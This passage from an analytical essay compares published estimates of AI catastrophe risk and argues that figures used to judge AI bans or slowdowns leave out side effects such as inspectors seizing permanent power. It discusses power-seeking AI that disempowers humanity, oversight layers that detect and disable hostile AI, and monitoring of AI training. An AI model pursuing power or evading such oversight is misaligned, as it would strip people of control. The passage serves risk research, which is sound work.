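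2. A government might secretly train AI on hidden chips. The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
3. Training might become so cheap that almost anyone could do it, and preventing this might require authoritarian measures.
4. The danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats would keep growing while people waited for AI that could help.

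Alexander discusses most of these risks in terms of years rather than probabilities, which still helps in comparing plans. If hidden projects and cheap training become serious only after a decade or more, they are weak objections to the year or two Amodei has in mind. The agreement could collapse much sooner. The forecasters' plan also includes what they call mutually assured compute destruction, and an attack on data centres could lead to war.

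Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, has published probabilities, which he calls guesses, for five broad courses the world might take. He revised them after the July letter. They concern which course people will choose, so they are more useful for estimating the baseline than for estimating *q*.

The baseline already includes some slowing. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model because of US officials' concerns. Companies might also slow down a little on their own. Qubit describes an informal show of hands that Kokotajlo took among about a hundred people, roughly 40 per cent of whom worked at leading AI companies. They typically expected a company that fully automated its AI research to be three months ahead of its rivals, and to give up only a third of that lead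 for safety. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore have to come mainly from coordination. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company can risk slowing down alone.

The table gives break-even probabilities for a coordinated slowdown. It uses the AI Futures Project's range for the baseline risk and invented figures for the reductions, and it treats all the catastrophes as equally bad.

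| Baseline risk | Slowdown cuts it by 10% | Slowdown cuts it by 30% | Slowdown cuts it by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Suppose a slowdown made China 20 percentage points more likely to lead in AI, and a Chinese lead made a permanent catastrophe 10 points more likely than an American one (these numbers are also invented). The route to catastrophe opened by the slowdown would then have a probability of 2 per cent, and the slowdown would lower total risk in every case except the top-left one. If a Chinese lead made catastrophe 50 points more likely, that probability would rise to 10 per cent, and the slowdown would lower total risk in only three of the nine cases.

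Bauschard's question about how a lead would turn into a disaster is therefore well worth studying under Graham and Wiener's rule. Answering it requires a comparison with an American lead, which carries its own dangers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters fear that even well-aligned AI could leave one person or a handful of people in control of the world's only superintelligence.

The July letter needs a separate calculation because its signatories asked only for tools to verify a slowdown. Developing these tools removes little risk until someone uses them, but the side effects of a slowdown, such as a Chinese lead or a sudden rush after an agreement collapses, would also not arise until then. The main side effect that could begin immediately is misuse of the monitoring technology.

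By mid-September, the chance of a coordinated slowdown looked small. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had rejected the idea and that China's *Global Times* had called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The embedded evaluators depend less on either government. Anthropic committed to accepting them whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The evaluators are unlikely to create a route to catastrophe, but the companies can ignore their findings unless a government gives the evaluators the power to stop a training run.

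## Why many published estimates leave out the side effects

Most people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe want to show how dangerous AI is, not to evaluate a ban. But people often cite these figures in arguments about bans, where it matters whether the figures include the dangers a ban would create.

Some side effects make the original danger worse. Grossi's failed ban raises the chance of an AI takeover by leaving people with outdated methods of controlling AI. A careful estimate of takeover risk should already allow for this. Other side effects lead to a different catastrophe, such as permanent rule by whoever gains control of the inspectors. Even a careful estimate will miss these if it counts only AI takeovers.

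### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is the easiest to check because he published a probability for every premise. He gave a 65 per cent chance that dangerous AI systems would be possible and affordable to build by 2070. Given that, he gave an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, and a 40 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If all of that held, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some deployed systems would seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage, a 40 per cent chance that this would grow until nearly everyone was permanently disempowered, and a 95 per cent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 per cent.

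In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. Being certain of the first two premises would have brought it only to 9.9 per cent, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

In these estimates, a defeater is something that would make a premise false. A scientific barrier would make the first premise false, and easy alignment would make the third false. The 60 per cent chance that power-seeking never grows into a global takeover includes cases where people notice the problem and stop it, perhaps with a ban after a frightening accident. Carlsmith's total therefore already reflects some chance that a ban would work. But the total covers only takeovers by AI, so if a ban succeeded and its inspectors then set up a permanent dictatorship, that future would not count as a catastrophe. He acknowledged this limit when he called the figure a lower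 bound.

### Forecasters and AI researchers

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a forecasting tournament run for the Forecasting Research Institute. The 169 participants included specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 per cent among superforecasters and 6 per cent among experts.

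The any-cause question is better for finding side effects, since it would cover a nuclear war that began as a dispute over a ban. But the organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so a dictatorship that kept billions of people alive would not count. The forecasts are also unconditional, so readers cannot work out from them what the participants expected a ban to do.

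Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) used a broader definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. They asked other respondents a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Because the answers depended so much on the wording, they could not be used to detect a side effect of a few percentage points.

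It is also unclear whether respondents should count a dictatorship that resulted from a ban as severe disempowerment, since AI would have caused it only indirectly. The respondents did take repression seriously. Nearly three-quarters thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### The four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. They describe four survival stories and give reasons to doubt each one.

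- In a technical plateau, science never finds a way to build extremely powerful AI. But a great deal of money and talent is going into the attempt, and millions of AI systems of merely human ability might be dangerous enough.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, although every country and company would gain by breaking it.
- In the alignment story, powerful AI exists but has no wish to destroy humanity. Indifference would be enough. However, an AI that ignored people would be of little use to them, so developers would go on to build one that did not.
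- In the oversight story, some AI systems do want to destroy humanity, but people always detect and disable them. Every method of doing this relies on something fallible, and small risks add up over thousands of years.

They compare the stories to four coins. Humanity tosses the next coin only if the last one came up tails, and dies out if all four do. Let *t*, *b*, *a* and *o* be the chances that the plateau, the ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then

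P(doom) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Someone who gives every story a 90 per cent chance gets a 0.01 per cent probability of catastrophe. Giving every story 50 per cent results in 6.25 per cent, and giving every story 10 per cent results in 65.6 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues also invent an "alignment fan", who gets 21.6 per cent, and a "cultural plateau fan", who gets 47.9 per cent. These inputs illustrate the method and are not based on data.

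The paper contains two arithmetic slips. For a person who gives each story a 5 to 25 per cent chance, it reports a chance of destruction of roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be about 32 per cent (0.75⁴). It also describes the optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is about three times the pessimist's.

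Neither slip affects the main argument that dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight must succeed at least three times in four when the plateaus fail to keep the probability of destruction at 5 per cent or less.

We can use the same model to evaluate a ban if we add the missing side effect. Let *r* be the share of successful bans that end in some other permanent catastrophe, such as a dictatorship. If powerful AI would otherwise have been built, a successful ban prevents destruction only if alignment and oversight would both have failed. The chance of that is (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*), so the ban does more harm than good if *r* is greater than that.

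Governments might also ban AI that science would never have produced. Cappelen and colleagues say it doesn't matter whether this case counts as a technical or a cultural plateau. That is true for their total, since humanity survives AI either way. The distinction matters once bans have side effects, because a needless ban removes no danger and can still produce a dictatorship. If a ban is equally likely to hold whether or not it is needed, the break-even value of *r* falls to (1 − *t*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

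| Illustrative person | P(doom) | Break-even *r* if every ban is needed | Break-even *r* if some are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 30% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.9% | 72% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 81% | 72.9% |

The chance that the ban succeeds, *b*, cancels out because it multiplies the benefit and the side effect equally, though it would matter if failed bans also did harm. The strong optimist should reject a ban if even one in a hundred successful bans leads to permanent dictatorship, while the pessimist could accept a ban even if most successful bans did. Two people who disagree about a ban may therefore have the same opinion of inspectors and differ only about whether alignment will work. These conclusions assume that the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad.

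### Surviving under a tyrant

Humanity can "survive" in this model and still lose a great deal. Cappelen and colleagues say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if it loses its autonomy because AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude "mere loss of control", where AI systems hold political power but leave people much freedom in their private lives. In one of their more optimistic alignment scenarios, AI runs the world government while humans flourish.

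In one version of the cultural plateau, the people in power ban AI to entrench their own authority. Under the definition, even this counts as survival, however long they stay in power and however they treat everyone else, because AI hasn't taken anyone's autonomy.

The even-odds case shows how much an estimate could leave out. A ban saves humanity in 25 per cent of futures and alignment does so in 12.5 per cent. Suppose a tenth of those bans led to permanent human tyranny and a fifth of the alignment successes left AI in charge for good (both fractions are invented). Each outcome would account for 2.5 per cent of all futures. A reader who regarded both as catastrophic would then put the total chance of catastrophe at 11.25 per cent instead of 6.25.

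Cappelen and colleagues invite readers to substitute their own definitions and say that their arguments don't depend on the choice. This is fair for their main conclusion, because a broader definition of doom only raises its probability. But they also use the stories to compare strategies, and the definition matters more there. It could make a ban look better than alignment research simply because the model can't account for the harm the ban caused.

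They do deal with some side effects, including the one in the Crucial Scenario and the loss of AI's help against other dangers. In their closing pages they also suggest how to include risks unrelated to AI. The analyst finds the risk from AI by subtracting the chance of destruction by something other than AI from the chance of destruction from all causes. Each survival story excludes the futures in which something else kills everyone. They leave the calculation to the reader and see no obvious reason why it would prove the strong optimist right.

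This procedure gives the right total only if the analyst lets the other risks change from one story to the next. If a ban made nuclear war more likely, the analyst would need to count the added risk in the ban story. That risk would be labeled "not AI", so a reader who looked only at the remaining AI risk would see the ban's benefit without the added risk of nuclear war.

Some of the replies that the journal invited to Cappelen and colleagues' paper bear on this omission. The failed ban that Grossi describes fits into the four-layer model because it would weaken one of the layers, oversight. The authoritarian backlash that concerns Sterri and Skjelbred is harder to include, because none of the layers represents a catastrophe that people cause by themselves.

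### A framework without a total

Sienicki and Sienicki offer no probability in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, but their accounting has more room for side effects than any of the numerical estimates. They separate a civilisation-scale disaster, C, from a permanent existential outcome, E. If *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once a disaster has happened, then

P(E) = P(C)(1 − *Q*) + P(E without C).

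The last term covers permanent losses that occur without a disaster. It was meant for gradual disempowerment, but an analyst could also include a quiet, permanent takeover by inspectors.

For example, suppose that disasters have a 20 per cent chance, a quarter of them are permanent, and there is also a 3 per cent chance of permanent loss without a disaster. The total risk of permanent loss is 8 per cent. Now suppose a ban cuts the chance of disaster to 8 per cent, but mostly by preventing recoverable ones, so that 40 per cent of those remaining are permanent. If enforcing the ban also raises the chance of permanent loss without a disaster to 6 per cent, the total risk is 9.2 per cent. In this invented example, the ban prevents more than half of all disasters but still makes permanent loss more likely. For this kind of reason, Sienicki and Sienicki tell readers to compare interventions by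 total risk.

An analyst would still have to decide whether a human dictatorship belongs in E, because the paper defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over its long-term future, and a dictator is part of humanity. The paper gives little detail on how large side effects might be, though it notes that anyone who requires stronger authorisation for risky actions must consider the harm that delay could cause.

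| Estimate | Outcome counted | Result | Could a ban's side effects enter the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Permanent takeover by power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% | Only those that make a takeover more likely |
| Karger and colleagues, AI question | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | Only those that make AI more likely to kill nearly everyone |
| Karger and colleagues, any cause | Extinction by 2100 | 1% and 6% | Any that kill nearly everyone |
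| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% or 10% | Depends on how each respondent reads the question |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Destruction by AI within a few thousand years | 0.01% to 65.6% | Only those that weaken another layer |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment | None given | Yes, if the analyst adds them |

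So none of these estimates gives total risk with and without a ban, though most may include the side effects that make AI itself more dangerous.

### Why the side effects go missing

The simplest explanation is scope, which is probably enough to explain Carlsmith's omission, since he set out to examine one argument about one kind of AI. For Karger and colleagues and Cappelen and colleagues, the omission comes mostly from their definitions. If the only possible outcomes are "extinct" and "not extinct", a free society and a permanent police state count as the same outcome.

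A lack of data is a weaker explanation. Nobody has good figures for how often inspectors would seize power, but nobody has good figures for AI takeovers either, and people publish estimates of those anyway. Rough estimates of permanent totalitarianism also exist, including Caplan's and the one from 80,000 Hours. Poor data could explain a wide range for the side effects, but not their omission.

Graham and Wiener found the same pattern among regulators, and Wiener restates the causes they identified in his 2020 essay. Agencies have a single mission and sometimes lack the legal authority to look beyond it. Specialised bodies divide problems between them, so nobody is responsible for how one body's work affects another's. Thinking broadly takes time and effort, and people naturally concentrate on one vivid threat. Regulators often don't consult the people a side effect would harm.

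Much of this seems to apply to AI. People who study loss of control and people who study dictatorships mostly work in different fields. A published survey about AI catastrophe polled AI researchers, few of whom are likely to be experts on secret police. The people with the most to fear from a captured inspection system may live in countries with no influence over its design.

But these causes come from cases of ordinary regulation, and applying them to AI forecasts is guesswork. The tournament is a partial counterexample. Its organisers brought together specialists in several dangers and gave them time to argue, but the questions didn't cover dictatorship, and including the missing experts doesn't help much if the questions leave out the risks they would raise.

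Graham and Wiener also proposed a council of risk analysts that would look ahead and settle conflicts between agencies. The World Bank later cited this idea when it recommended national risk boards. Such a council could ask for estimates of both how much a measure or event would reduce AI risk and what side effects it would have, since no single research group has much reason to produce both.

### When leaving them out is reasonable

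An estimate of the danger from misaligned AI can leave out the risk of dictatorship without being faulty, just as a doctor can report how many people die of a cancer without listing the side effects of chemotherapy. People can use the estimate to judge whether the danger deserves attention, which was Carlsmith's purpose.

A forecast of all catastrophes may already include side effects. A forecaster who thinks a ban is possible should consider how it might go wrong and include that in the average. In the invented five-route example, total risk is 22.6 per cent without a ban and 14.4 per cent with one that creates a 10 per cent chance of repression. If the forecaster gives the ban a 10 per cent chance, the overall forecast is 0.9 × 22.6 + 0.1 × 14.4, or 21.8 per cent.

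A forecaster who forgot about repression would use 4.9 per cent for the futures with a ban and arrive at 20.8 per cent overall. The mistake changes that total by only one percentage point, which nobody would notice in such a forecast. Someone who used the same reasoning to decide whether to adopt the ban would be wrong by 9.5 points about the risk under it. Forecasters have little reason to think hard about the side effects of policies they consider unlikely, and campaigners for those policies then use estimates that leave those effects out.

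Leaving out side effects becomes an error when somebody uses the estimate to judge a measure or event that would block catastrophe. A campaigner who says that a ban would remove Carlsmith's 10 per cent risk is ignoring any dangers the ban would create, but that is the campaigner's mistake, not Carlsmith's. The criticism applies more to Cappelen and colleagues, because they say the best safety strategy depends on which survival stories are likely and how far people can change the odds. The choice also depends on each strategy's side effects.

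### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Forecasters can supply much of what is missing if they are asked the same question twice, once with a policy and once without it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biological risks in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people.

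The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year. The figure rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if, in addition, screening of orders for synthetic genes was compulsory and AI companies kept their models private and protected them against users who try to get round the safety rules.

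These forecasts are close to what a risk comparison needs because they give the danger before and after a measure, but they cover only the target risk. If keeping models private slowed vaccine research, some of the harm would appear in the forecasts as more deaths in human-caused epidemics. The forecasts would not include extra deaths in natural epidemics or any danger from concentrating powerful AI in a few companies.

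Leaving out side effects probably matters little for these safeguards. They appear to reduce yearly risk by about 1.1 percentage points (this is the difference between two medians, which may not equal the median difference), and it is hard to see how screening gene orders could add a comparable risk. A worldwide ban with intrusive inspectors might have larger side effects. The study's design could estimate them if the organisers also asked about permanent dictatorship and catastrophe from any cause.

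Surveys that ask forecasters to estimate the risk if governments adopt a safeguard would have to word that condition carefully, because governments might adopt strict safeguards only after an attack, when the danger was already higher than usual. Asking forecasters to imagine that governments adopt the measure next year, whatever else is going on, avoids most of this problem. The answers would still be unreliable, because forecasters have no record of past AI bans to learn from.

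However, researchers can measure some parts of a route. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest replacing the unanswerable question about extinction with narrower ones, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they stop it after detecting it. Researchers could ask similar questions about an opened route, for example how often inspection agencies obey courts that rule against them, or how often governments give up emergency powers on schedule.

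### Counting only the side effects

Some critics of AI regulation make the opposite mistake. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the free-market think tank Competitive Enterprise Institute, recommends risk-risk analysis as one of three ways to rank policies, alongside cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis. He points out that bans might hold back well-meaning developers and give rogue states or terrorists the lead, and that a global surveillance regime could itself threaten civilisation. He says analysts must weigh the risks of acting against those of not acting.

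Broughel considers eight scenarios, which differ in whether artificial general intelligence is feasible, how dangerous it is, and whether a solution is impossible, expensive or cheap. In each, he compares prevention (regulation and bans) with resilience (relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens). He finds resilience better in four scenarios and prevention clearly better in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default.

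Resilience comes out ahead in four scenarios, but in those the technology is impossible or harmless, or prevention can't work, so prevention could hardly have come out ahead in any of them. Where the danger is existential and a solution exists, the table lists only "prevention or resilience", even when the solution is cheap. Counting rows also gives every scenario the same weight, however likely or terrible it is.

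Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses an existential danger that a ban could reduce, and that in those futures the ban would lower the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points. On average, the ban removes 3 points of risk. If it also creates a 2 per cent chance of permanent repression in every future, total risk falls by about one point, but at 4 per cent it rises by about one point. Resilience would still come out better in the same four rows of the table in either case, so counting rows doesn't show whether the ban raises or lowers total risk.

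Broughel is right that a ban could increase existential risk, and he accepts that extreme measures sometimes make sense. But listing only a ban's dangers, or only AI's, cannot show whether a ban is a good idea. Rascoff and Revesz made much the same complaint about earlier risk-risk analyses.

### What an estimate should report

Sienicki and Sienicki think a single probability of extinction can be informative if its author is clear about the period, the assumptions, the evidence and the outcome. An estimate that people might use to judge a ban needs a little more:

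- which outcomes count as catastrophe, over what period, and whether permanent rule by human beings is one of them;
- which policies the forecaster expects governments to adopt, and with what probability;
- the chance of catastrophe from any cause if governments attempt the ban and if they don't, with failed attempts included;
- the most important opened route, with its probability in both cases and the evidence for it.

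Many forecasters will not be able to estimate the last item. They can leave the probability as *q* and publish the break-even value. A reader who knows more about dictatorships than about AI can then judge whether the true probability is likely to be higher.
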